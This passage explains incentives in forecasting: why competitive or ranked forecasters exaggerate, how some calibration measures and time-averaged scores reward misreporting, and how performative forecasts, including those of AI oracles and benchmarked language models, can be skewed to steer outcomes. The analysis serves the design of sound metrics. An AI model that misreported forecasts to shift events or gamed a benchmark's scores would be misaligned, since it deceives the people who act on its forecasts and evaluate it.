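Most forecasters care about both accuracy and winning. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model two forecasters whose payoff combines a proper score with a bonus for beating the other. They find that competitive forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities toward 0 or 1.

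A simplified version shows why. Let w be the weight on winning and 1 − w the weight on the Brier score. Suppose that the rival's report is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the outcome. A report of p then wins with probability p if the event happens and 1 − p if it does not. For a forecaster who believes q, the chance of winning is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), which rises with p whenever q is above 0.5. Balancing this gain against the cost of lying gives the best report:

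p = q + w(2q − 1) / (2(1 − w)), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

A forecaster whose belief is 0.7 does best to report 0.75 if w = 0.2 and 0.9 if w = 0.5. At a belief of 0.5, the best report is 0.5.

Lichtendahl and Winkler also show how a decision maker can correct for the exaggeration. In the simplified version, someone who knows that w = 0.2 can convert a report of 0.75 back to 0.7. The correction fails when competition is stronger. If w = 0.5, every belief of 0.75 or more produces a report of 1, so nobody can recover the original belief from that report.

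Exaggeration does not always hurt the people who use the forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and others in which the simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better aggregation methods, some of which move the average toward the extremes, consistently outperform simple averaging and can use honest reports.

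Some competitors choose their forecasts to improve their rank. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data science platform Kaggle to forecast a US college basketball tournament. Witkowski and colleagues recount that he modeled the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues restore honesty by making the winner random. Their Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition, or ELF, has four steps:

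1. Each of the n forecasters reports a probability for every event before the first one resolves.
2. For each event, the organizer gives every report a proper score R between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier penalty.
3. Forecaster i's chance of winning on that event is 1/n + (1/n)(Rᵢ − the average R of the others).
4. The organizer averages each forecaster's chances over all the events and draws one winner with those probabilities.

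The chances of winning are never negative and always add up to 1. A forecaster can influence only her own score in the formula, so she maximizes her chance of winning by maximizing her expected score. Subtracting the others' average comes from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), which used it to set payments. Dividing each score by the total instead would bias the reports, because the total depends on the outcome.

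ELF assumes that each forecaster cares only about winning this prize. They need not be risk-neutral, since each either wins or does not. The events may be correlated, and forecasters may believe that their rivals know more than they do. The organizer cannot use the log score because it has no lower limit.

ELF often picks the wrong winner. Suppose every event has probability 0.7, and one of two forecasters always reports 0.7 while the other always reports 0.9. The accurate forecaster's chance of winning is 0.46 on an event that happens and 0.66 on one that does not, for an average of 0.52. Adding more events does not raise this average. With n forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among ten wins at most 20% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other honest contest does better for two forecasters and one event.

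I-ELF, a second version for many events, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. In the same example, the accurate forecaster wins about 66% of the time with 100 events and 90% with 1,000. Under the usual rule, where the best total score wins, the accurate forecaster would win about 99% of the time with 100 events if neither forecaster changed their reports in response to the rule. I-ELF therefore needs many more events to identify the better forecaster as reliably. It also assumes that a forecaster can't learn anything about one event from information about another, which is doubtful for questions about the same election or war.

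### Do more events restore honesty?

Monroe and colleagues show that forecasters are not always nearly honest in a long contest, though many organizers assume they will be because luck evens out. In their counterexample, one forecaster knows the probability of every event, and the rivals, who know nothing, report 0.5.

Suppose that there is one such rival, and that the informed forecaster can always name an outcome with probability 0.9. If she reports 0.9, she gains 0.24 points on the rival when that outcome occurs and loses 0.56 when it doesn't, so she wins the contest if fewer than 30% of the events surprise her. If she reports 0.7 instead, she gains 0.16 or loses 0.24, and she wins if fewer than 40% surprise her. Hedging toward the rival's reports lowers her expected score but protects her lead.

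Monroe and colleagues prove that this kind of hedge beats near-honesty in arbitrarily long contests, even if the rivals' reports differ slightly from 0.5. But the benefit soon shrinks to almost nothing as the number of events grows. With 10 events, hedging raises the informed forecaster's chance of winning from 95.9% to 99.3%. With 100 events, the informed forecaster loses less than once in ten million contests by reporting honestly. Even a small reward for the score itself would then outweigh the benefit of hedging.

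A forecaster who is far behind has the opposite incentive, to exaggerate. This lowers her expected score but makes it more variable, which helps her because she can win only with an unusually good score.

Between these extremes, forecasters can do best by reporting almost honestly. Monroe and colleagues study two forecasters who both think they have a reasonable chance of winning and are unsure how the other will score. The scores on the other events could leave them almost anywhere near a tie, so each extra point on one event adds about the same amount to the chance of winning. This makes the payoff nearly linear in the score, so the best report is close to the true belief. The bound on misreporting shrinks as events are added, but more events also make it clearer which forecaster is better, and the result no longer applies once one of them is clearly ahead.

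With more than two strong forecasters, each has to beat the best of the others, and Monroe and colleagues expect exaggeration to return. Simulations in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) fit this expectation. In a five-question contest with 30 rivals, a forecaster who knew the true distributions finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she answered honestly and 17.3% when she distorted two answers. In another simulation, with ten yes/no questions, some skilled forecasters took their answer closest to 50% and changed it to 0% or 100% at random. These forecasters reached the top five more often than equally skilled honest ones.

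### Scores averaged over a question's life

Many platforms let forecasters update their answers until a question resolves, then average the Brier penalty over time. Sempere and Lawsen proved that the version used by Good Judgment Open and several related platforms was not proper. It averaged the penalty over the period from opening to resolution, so the first days of a question counted for more if it resolved early.

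In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it does not, the question stays open for a year and resolves as "no". A forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and 0 after that. If the event happens, those two weeks are the question's whole life and the penalty is (1 − p)². If it does not, they are only 2/52 of its life. The expected penalty is

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²,

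which is lowest at p = 0.74. The forecaster should report 74% when she believes 10%. The distortion grows as the early period becomes a smaller part of the question's life. For a 1% chance of an event on the first day of a two-year question, the best report is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, but their calculation enters the 1% as 1.)

Dividing by the question's full scheduled length, even if it resolves early, fixes the problem. Both terms in the example are then multiplied by 2/52, and the best report is 10%. This amounts to asking a separate question each day and scoring each one properly. However, questions that resolve early are worth fewer points, which confuses users. Metaculus already used this kind of weighting in 2021.

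According to Sempere and Lawsen, Good Judgment had raised the flaw during an earlier US government forecasting tournament, but the other participants voted against correcting it. Superforecasters' internal platform uses a proper scoring rule. Sempere and Lawsen also suggest that the flaw may have contributed to the apparent success of extremizing, the practice of moving a crowd's average forecast toward 0 or 1, though they think the effect was probably small.

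Averaging over questions creates another problem if forecasters can choose which ones to answer. A forecaster with an average penalty of 0.09 should skip every question whose probability is between 0.1 and 0.9, even if she knows that probability exactly. Requiring an answer to every question removes this incentive.

### Calibration error can reward misreporting

Researchers often report calibration separately from the Brier score. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, they group forecasts by stated probability and find the gap in each group between that probability and the share of events that happened. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its group.

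Suppose a forecaster predicts ten fair coin tosses, then ten events it knows will not happen and ten it knows will. An honest forecaster reports 0.5, 0 and 1 respectively. If six tosses land heads, its calibration error is (10/30) × 0.1 = 0.033. A strategic forecaster sees the six heads and also reports 0.5 for two of the events it knows will not happen. Six of its twelve forecasts of 0.5 then come true, so its calibration error is zero. Its total Brier penalty is 3, compared with 2.5 for the honest forecaster.

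*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) uses an example of this kind to show that the common calibration measures all have this flaw. It also proves that the problem extends beyond special sequences. When events are independent and their probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, a strategic forecaster can make smooth calibration error, a standard measure, grow far more slowly than an honest forecaster would.

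Proper scores avoid the flaw, but they do not measure calibration alone. A perfectly calibrated, honest forecaster of coin tosses still incurs a Brier penalty of 0.25 per toss, however many tosses it forecasts. Haghtalab and colleagues want a measure that is complete, meaning that the average penalty for correct probabilities shrinks toward zero, and sound, meaning that the average penalty for consistently wrong ones does not. They compute smooth calibration error on a random subset of the forecasts and average over all subsets. A forecaster cannot tell which past errors will count, so it gains little by balancing them. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's expected penalty is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest achievable one.

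Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that no sound and complete measure can be exactly truthful when the forecaster sees each outcome before its next report. The difficulty comes from rare runs of luck. If ten fair tosses all land tails, which happens once in 1,024 sequences, honest forecasts of 0.5 look badly calibrated. The forecaster can then improve its record by reporting 0.5 for ten events that it knows will happen. Because such runs are rare, the expected gain from misreporting can be tiny. They build measures that subtract an allowance for ordinary sampling error and add a small Brier term. Under the best of these, the ratio of the honest forecaster's penalty to the lowest achievable one approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the number of forecasts grows.

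*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that a calibration measure can be exactly truthful if the forecaster submits every report before seeing any outcome. Developers can meet this condition when testing a language model by asking it each question without revealing how the others resolved.

### The rules for AI forecasters

*ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, states that the Brier score gives participants an incentive to report truthfully. But an ordinary leaderboard is a deterministic contest, and no such contest makes honesty strictly best for a participant that wants only a high rank. The practical question is how much this distorts forecasts.

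Since March 2026, ForecastBench's main metric has been the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the average Brier penalty). Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, first described the index as strictly proper, then corrected themselves after readers objected. On a single question, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 gets the best expected score by reporting 1. The distortion shrinks as questions are added. For N independent questions with the same probability q, the best report is approximately q + (2q − 1)/(2N). For a belief of 0.7, that is about 0.72 with 10 questions and 0.7004 with 500.

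The square root does not affect the ranking, because ForecastBench applies it after averaging. A participant that cares about rank therefore faces the same incentives as in a contest for the best total score. ForecastBench also adjusts for difficulty, since participants answer different questions. It subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier penalty and adds back the average difficulty (*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, 2026). *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, reports that the tournament leaderboard uses the market forecast's own Brier penalty as the estimate for market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. A participant that cannot move the market forecast cannot change this adjustment, so the adjustment does not alter its incentives. Participants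 must also answer 95% of the questions to appear, and ForecastBench fills in the rest at 0.5, which discourages them from picking easy questions.

Dominus tested 527 entries on market questions and found none that demonstrably beat the market price after correcting for the number of tests. Many entrants see an earlier market price before they forecast. A model that copies it may still be reporting truthfully, because the price may be its best estimate. But a high rank earned this way shows little about the model's own forecasting ability.

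**Metaculus bot tournaments.** Metaculus has compared bots with professional forecasters using a score that *AI forecasting in 2026* calls a head-to-head spot peer score. A peer score compares a forecaster's log score with the others' log scores, and "spot" means that only the forecast in place at a set time counts. Scoring at a single time avoids the problem with time averages, and subtracting the others' scores doesn't change the forecaster's incentive.

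Prizes can still distort the incentive to forecast truthfully. In spring 2026, 111 bots from outside Metaculus competed for $50,000 on 297 questions. Suppose the organizer divides such a pool in proportion to the square of each positive total score, a formula Metaculus has used in its tournaments. The expected square of a total is the square of its mean plus its variance, so a riskier set of forecasts can earn more even if its expected score is slightly lower. The variance matters less for a bot whose expected total is large compared with the random variation in that total.

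The **Prophet Arena** benchmark takes its questions from live prediction markets and gives every model the same news sources and market prices. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) used it to evaluate models on 1,367 events by Brier score, calibration error and returns from betting at market prices.

Of the Brier score, calibration error and betting returns, only the Brier score is strictly proper. Calibration error can be lower for a model that withholds what it knows, even if the model never sees an outcome. Suppose that 50 events have probability 0.1 and 50 have probability 0.9. Honest forecasts have an expected calibration error of about 0.033, because each group has its own sampling error. A model that reports 0.5 for every event has an expected error of only about 0.024, because the errors in the two groups partly cancel, but its Brier penalty is 0.25, compared with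 0.09 for honest forecasts. Betting returns may not depend on the exact forecast. If a bettor stakes a fixed sum on whichever side a forecast favors, forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 earn the same return at a market price of 0.5.

Prophet Arena also collects several forecasts of each event before it resolves. Averaging their scores preserves the incentive to forecast truthfully if the number and weight of the forecasts are fixed in advance. If an event that resolves early has fewer forecasts but still gets full weight, forecasters again face the incentive that Sempere and Lawsen identified.

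### Choosing models by rank

Even if a language model has no preference about its rank on a benchmark, its developer can create the same pressure by testing several versions and keeping the one with the best score. Sempere and Lawsen point out that flawed incentives can have an effect even when no one deliberately responds to them, because the forecasters who happen to behave in the rewarded way end up ranked highest.

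The effect shrinks as the number of questions grows. Suppose again that every event has probability 0.7, and that a developer compares an accurate model, which reports 0.7, with an overconfident one, which reports 0.9. The developer picks the overconfident model 70% of the time after one question, 27% after ten and about 1% after a hundred. These figures assume that the questions are independent. A hundred questions that depend on the same few events can be as unreliable as a much smaller set.

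Small differences in skill also take longer to detect. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, acknowledges that its 50-round evaluation has only marginal statistical power. The more versions of a system are tested, the more the best result is likely to be partly due to luck. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* made this objection to ForecastBench's repeated comparisons of AI systems with a fixed human score. Good Judgment has an interest in the dispute because it sells human forecasts, but the statistical point is sound.

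Developers can reduce the pressure by comparing average proper scores over many independent questions and treating small differences as ties. They can also choose a model on one set of questions and report its score on another. Metaculus did this in spring 2026, when it selected the ten best bots on questions that only bots answered and compared them with professionals on 99 other questions. Luck on the first set then doesn't inflate the reported score, but the developer may still have chosen an overconfident model.

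## Forecasts that change the outcome by being published

People usually read a forecast to act on it, and their actions can change the event. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives everyday examples. A navigation system that tells everyone leaving a concert which route is fastest can fill that route with cars. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. A school that expects a student to drop out may step in and help the student graduate. These forecasts are performative, meaning that publishing them changes the probability of the event they predict. Proper scoring rules do not guarantee honesty for such forecasts, so even a forecaster that makes a single report, has no rivals and whose only incentive is its score may gain by misreporting.

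### Fixed points

Oesterheld and colleagues use a function f to describe how a forecast influences the event it predicts. If the forecaster publishes p, the event's probability becomes f(p). A fixed point is a forecast for which f(p) = p, so it is still correct after people react to it. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because readers can rely on such a forecast when they decide what to do.

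In their example, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Any other forecast becomes wrong when the newspaper publishes it. A forecast of 0.5 makes the probability 0.476, and a forecast of 0.7 makes it 0.718. If the newspaper kept replacing its forecast with the resulting probability, it would drift from 0.5 down to 0.1, or from 0.7 up to 0.9.

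If f is continuous, a fixed point always exists, because a curve that runs from the left edge of the unit square to the right edge must meet the diagonal. There is only one fixed point if a change in the forecast always produces a smaller change in the probability. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the existence result to two 1954 papers, one by Grunberg and Modigliani and one by Simon. Both papers answered the view, already decades old, that nobody could correctly predict social events in public.

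If people's response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no forecast that is accurate once published. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 0.5, and distancing always prevents such an outbreak. The true probability is then 0 after a forecast above 0.5 and 1 after any other forecast.

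### What the score rewards

When f has several fixed points, the score favors some of them over others. An honest forecaster's expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 0.1 and at 0.9 but 0.24 at 0.6. A forecaster that published only fixed points would therefore avoid 0.6. It would be indifferent between 0.1 and 0.9, even though the bank probably survives in one case and probably collapses in the other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point between two others never scores best, because the honest expected score G is convex. A forecaster that publishes only fixed points never misreports, but its score gives it a stake in which of several honest forecasts comes true.

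A forecaster that is free to publish any report can score even better by misreporting. In the bank example, a report of 1 raises the probability of a run to 0.946, so the expected Brier penalty is 0.054, lower than at any fixed point. Under the log score, a report of 1 has an infinite expected penalty, but the best report is still about 0.97, which raises the probability of a run to about 0.94. Under both scores, the forecaster does best by overstating the probability of a run, which makes a run more likely.

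A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the highest expected score once its effect on the outcome is counted. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that, in general, a performatively optimal forecast need not be a fixed point, and vice versa. A fixed point is much easier to verify, because this only requires comparing the forecast with the probability it produces. Proving that a forecast is optimal requires knowing what every other forecast would have produced.

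### A worked example

Misreporting can pay even if there is only one fixed point and the influence is modest. Suppose that the fixed point is 0.8, and a fifth of any change in the forecast passes into the outcome:

f(p) = 0.8 + 0.2(p − 0.8) = 0.64 + 0.2p.

The expected Brier penalty is still a cost of lying plus a remainder, but the remainder now depends on the report:

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

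| Report | True probability after publication | Cost of lying | Remainder | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.0016 | 0.1539 | 0.1555 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.0064 | 0.1476 | 0.1540 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.0144 | 0.1411 | 0.1555 |
| 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.0256 | 0.1344 | 0.1600 |

To find the exact optimum, multiply out the penalty, which gives p² − 2p·f(p) + f(p), and substitute for f(p). The result is

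0.6p² − 1.08p + 0.64.

The slope of the expected penalty, 1.2p − 1.08, is zero at p = 0.9. The forecaster therefore reports 0.90, which changes the true probability to 0.82 and lowers the expected penalty from 0.160 to 0.154.

The forecaster gains because small lies add little to its expected penalty. Raising the report from 0.80 to 0.81 adds only 0.000064 to the penalty for lying, but it lowers the rest of the expected penalty by about 0.0012. Over many cases like this one, events forecast at 0.90 would happen only 82% of the time. A calibration check could detect the gap, but ordinary overconfidence would produce the same result.

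Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, derives a general formula. If the fixed point is p* and a share α of any change in the forecast passes into the outcome, the best report is

p* + α(2p* − 1)/(2 − 4α), limited to the range from 0 to 1,

provided that α is below 0.5. With p* = 0.8 and α = 0.3, the forecaster does best to report 1, although the true probability is then only 0.86. The same algebra covers people who push against the forecast. If α = −0.2, the best report is 0.757, which raises the true probability to 0.809. Here the forecaster understates the event because doing so makes it more predictable.

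### Why optimal reports are almost never honest

Other strictly proper rules have the same problem. A forecaster's expected score is the height at f(p) of the tangent to G at p, which is G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p). Unless the best report is 0 or 1, the slope of this expression is zero there, so

p − f(p) = f′(p) · G′(p)/G″(p).

The left side is the error in the published forecast. It is zero only if f′(p) = 0 or G′(p) = 0. In the first case, a small change in the report would not affect the event. In the second, a small change in the event's probability would not affect an honest forecaster's expected score. For the Brier score, G′(p) is zero only at 0.5.

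Let f give the probability of the event as a function of the published forecast, so that a fixed point is a forecast that matches the probability it produces. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that an optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 is also a fixed point is zero. They also prove that no strictly proper rule guarantees that the optimal report is a fixed point, even when people's reactions dampen the forecast's influence. For any such rule and any point strictly between 0 and 1, there is some f that has that point as its only fixed point but for which a different report has a higher expected score.

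The equation also limits the size of the error. The error grows with the strength of the forecast's influence, f′, and with the forecaster's gain from shifting the event's probability, G′. It shrinks as the rule punishes small misreports more sharply, as measured by G″. If the slope of f never exceeds L in size, the error is at most L/2 under the Brier score and about 0.22L under the log score. When L is below 1, dividing these limits by 1 − L gives the greatest possible distance between the report and the fixed point. In the worked example, the error under the Brier score is 0.08, and the limit is 0.10. Under the log score, the best report would be about 0.855 and the true probability 0.811, an error of 0.044.

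### Choosing a better scoring rule

For yes/no events, a sponsor can make the error as small as it likes by choosing a rule for which G′/G″ is small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with exponential rules. If G′(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K at every probability, so the error is at most L/K. With K = 20, the forecaster in the worked example reports 0.8125, and the true probability becomes 0.8025.

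Achieving this accuracy makes the stakes extremely uneven. With K = 20, a small misreport is penalized about 22,000 times as heavily at 0.75 as at 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that guarantees small errors has this defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They point out that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. A model trained on such a rule might also predict badly wherever the stakes are low. Turtel and colleagues found poor calibration after training on Beta(8,8), which makes this a realistic concern.

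An exponential rule also gives the forecaster a strong preference about the outcome. The expected score from an honest forecast rises with p, so in the bank example the forecaster would publish a forecast close to the fixed point at 0.9. A sponsor that wanted to prevent a run could use the mirror image of the rule, which favors the fixed point at 0.1. But the sponsor would have to know which outcome is better, and the forecaster would be trying to bring it about.

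With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A yes/no forecast can only move up or down, but a forecast of three outcomes can also move sideways, among forecasts with equal honest expected scores, while people's reactions push the true probabilities toward a more predictable mix. To deter this, G would have to curve sharply in the sideways direction. Its contours of equal score would then have to bend tightly along their whole length, which a contour of any substantial size cannot do. Oesterheld and colleagues use this to prove that when influence is weak, no rule can guarantee an error below about 0.013L, where the error is the straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities. This bound is low enough that rules much better than the Brier score may exist.

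### How large the errors are in simulations

To see how large the errors would typically be under the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated events with five outcomes. They drew five probability distributions at random, one for each outcome, and set the true distribution to their average, weighted by the forecast's probabilities. They generated 1,000 of these mappings from forecast to true distribution and searched numerically for the best report under each. They abandoned 52 searches that ran longer than two minutes.

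In the other 948 runs, the average distance between the report and the true distribution was 0.100, about the error produced by moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Half of the errors were between 0.042 and 0.138. The average distance between the report and the fixed point was 0.152. Errors tended to be larger when the forecast had more influence (a correlation of 0.31) and when the fixed point was further from giving all five outcomes equal probability (a correlation of 0.41).

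The experiment did not train a forecaster, so these are the errors of an ideal strategist. Whether a trained model would make such reports depends on the training procedure, and some procedures lead to fixed points instead. The simulated forecasts also had a strong influence on the outcome. The regression line that Oesterheld and colleagues fitted implies that a change in the forecast could move the outcome by up to 56% of that change, on average. Most public forecasts probably have much less influence.

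The influence of a real forecast is hard to measure. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on political prediction markets, explains that donors, journalists and campaigns respond to polls, debates and market prices at the same time, and that existing research cannot yet isolate the effect of the prices. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because a high price may attract support to a candidate but may also mobilize the other side or persuade supporters to stay home. The direction determines whether a strategic forecaster would exaggerate or understate the candidate's chances.

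### Audits

A sponsor could punish misreporting directly instead of changing the scoring rule. Chan models an audit whose expected penalty grows with the squared gap between the report and the event's probability before publication. If that probability is also 0.8 in the worked example, an expected penalty equal to the squared gap lowers the forecaster's best report from 0.90 to 0.8375, and one of five times the squared gap lowers it to 0.811.

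No finite audit cost brings the report all the way to 0.8, because a slight exaggeration adds almost nothing to the expected cost while the forecaster still gains from making the event more predictable. Chan proves that this holds for every strictly proper rule unless the probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. The alternative is to keep the audit but pay a fixed salary instead of rewarding accuracy. The forecaster's only concern is then to avoid being caught, so honesty is the best strategy.

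The auditor needs a way to tell how far the report is from the truth. Chan suggests that investigators could subpoena a financial institution's documents, but sees no clear way to impose a comparable penalty on an AI system. Chan also concedes that the model assumes the true probability is known, although a false forecast can look as plausible as a true one.

The probability before publication may also be the wrong target. In Chan's second model, confident forecasts push the probability toward 0.5, as when voters stay home because their candidate seems certain to win. If the probability is 0.9 before publication, a forecast of 0.9 reduces it to 0.644. A salaried expert who is audited would still publish 0.9, although the fixed point, where the forecast equals the probability after publication, is about 0.78.

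### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose removing the influence from the score. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. They were concerned that a very capable one might use its answers to manipulate people. In their design, a random process occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automated system waits for the outcome and gives the oracle a proper score. If people do read the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero whatever happens. Its reward is

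R = I · S,

where S is the proper score and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle earns points only when its answer cannot affect the event, so its best report is the probability of the event given that nobody reads the answer.

That report can be wrong when people do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors see a forecast, a company's profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. Take a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast. The trained network predicts 6, and publication raises the profit to 7.8. The fixed point, the forecast that would still be correct after publication, is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

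Heitzig objects that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because anyone who asks the question will read the answer. This is a serious problem for an investor who wants to know what the company will actually earn, but it matters less for a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that prove false because someone acted on them. The probability of a disaster if nobody hears the warning is therefore useful to them. That paper also describes a variant in which the erasure happens only inside the system's planning model, so users would not lose any answers.

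In Armstrong and O'Rourke's original design, the operator must be willing to lose some answers and able to score them automatically. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to test the treatment after an erasure, even though nobody has seen the forecast. The system also learns slowly. If the operator erases one answer in a hundred, the system learns from only one question in a hundred.

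After an erasure, the operator must also avoid putting the same question to a second oracle. Otherwise, the first oracle's best report will take account of the second one's published answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, think users would probably reword important questions and ask them again, which would have the same effect.

They also describe how two companies with separate oracles could bring fixed points back. Suppose two oracles forecast the profit of the company above, and investors can still see one forecast when the other is hidden. Each oracle then learns to predict 4.2 plus 60% of the other's forecast, and both end up predicting 10.5. To prevent this, the companies would have to hide both forecasts on the same occasions.

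### Forecasts conditional on the response

A forecaster can also give a separate forecast for each way people might respond. In the Covid-19 example, no single probability of many cases was correct, but the forecaster can correctly say that many cases will occur without social distancing and few with it. Policymakers' reaction then determines which forecast applies but does not make either one false. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for several emissions scenarios.

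Boeken and colleagues call a target forecast-invariant if its probability, given the condition, does not depend on the forecast. Their 2025 theorem states when a diagram of causes and effects is enough to guarantee this. The condition must separate the forecast from the outcome, which normally imposes two requirements:

- The forecast affects the outcome only through the condition. If people also stay home because the forecast frightened them, conditioning on the official policy is not enough.
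- The condition and the outcome have no unmeasured common cause. Suppose that policymakers also have confidential data on infections. If they impose distancing despite a reassuring forecast, the confidential data were probably alarming, so the expected number of cases given distancing depends on what the forecast said.

If the diagram does not guarantee this separation, at least one situation consistent with the diagram has no correct forecast. A particular situation may still have one, but the forecaster cannot infer that from the diagram alone.

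In practice, to condition a forecast on people's response, the forecaster needs to know how they will respond and be able to observe the response. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could forecast default at each interest rate. That would account for the effect of charging more, but not for borrowers who change their payment habits to get a better score. Conditioning is useless if the response is itself the event. A forecast of a bank run affects the outcome by leading readers to withdraw their money, but those withdrawals are the run, so a forecaster who conditions on them has nothing left to predict.

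Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can reward misreporting even when the target is forecast-invariant, because a false forecast may lead people to choose the condition under which the outcome is easiest to predict.

### Comparing the forecast with several outcomes

Boeken and colleagues therefore propose a different kind of score. The forecaster gains from its influence by shrinking the remainder f(p)(1 − f(p)) in the Brier penalty. If the sponsor could subtract that remainder, only the cost of lying would be left. A single outcome is not enough to estimate it, but two can be. In the simplest case, where one forecast p applies to two independent events, their formula reduces to the product of the two errors,

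(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p),

where each y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The expected value of this penalty is (f(p) − p)². In the worked example, it is zero for a report of 0.80 and 0.0064 for a report of 0.90, so the forecaster no longer gains by exaggerating.

This also removes the preference for predictable outcomes. In the bank example, all three fixed points would have an expected penalty of zero, so something other than the score would determine which one the forecaster chooses.

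The method requires at least two independent outcomes for each condition under the same published forecast. A lender that gives many borrowers the same risk estimate could use it, but someone forecasting a single election could not. If the forecast makes borrowers' outcomes correlated, the product of the errors includes that correlation, and the forecaster may again gain by choosing a forecast that changes it. A larger sample makes the penalty less noisy but does not change the incentive.

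### Choosing among several honest forecasts

A forecaster that always publishes a fixed point may still have to choose among several. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an AI oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each prove correct if published, so the oracle's choice among them would set the startup's chance of success, although nobody asked it to make that decision.

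Heitzig proposes reporting a range set by a rule fixed in advance. In the simplest version, one end of the range is the probability if no forecast is published, and the other is the fixed point that repeated correction would reach from there. In the bank example, if the probability of a run without a forecast is 0.4, repeated correction leads to 0.1, so the oracle reports a range from 0.1 to 0.4. This version assumes, among other things, that people never react more extremely to a range than to the single numbers within it.

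The range may be too wide to be useful. For the startup, a version of the rule that includes every fixed point gives 0.1 to 0.9. The method also depends on predicting how people would react to many forecasts that nobody will publish. Only the published forecast can be compared with an outcome, and Heitzig lists estimating the other reactions as an open problem.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, have separate software choose among the fixed points instead of the forecaster. They are developing Scientist AI, a design meant to make predictions without pursuing goals. An earlier paper on the design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), acknowledged that performative forecasts are a concern even for an oracle that is only trying to be correct. In the 2026 version, a predictor estimates what would happen if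 each possible forecast were published. The software then chooses a fixed point according to written criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the safer one. If there is no fixed point, the software can choose a forecast that comes as close as possible to being one.

This makes the choice visible, but someone still has to decide which future is better. The result also depends on the predictor's estimates of what would happen under forecasts that nobody publishes. If those estimates are wrong, the software could choose the wrong future, and no outcome would reveal the mistake.

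## Forecasters who can act on the outcome or have stakes elsewhere

Forecasters can sometimes change an event by acting on it, as well as by publishing a forecast. For example, an employee who forecasts whether a product will launch on time can also work harder or cause a delay. Such forecasters don't need to misreport, because they can make the event more predictable and then forecast it truthfully. Other forecasters can't affect the event but profit elsewhere if people believe a particular forecast, which gives them a reason to misreport.

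### What it is worth to fix the result

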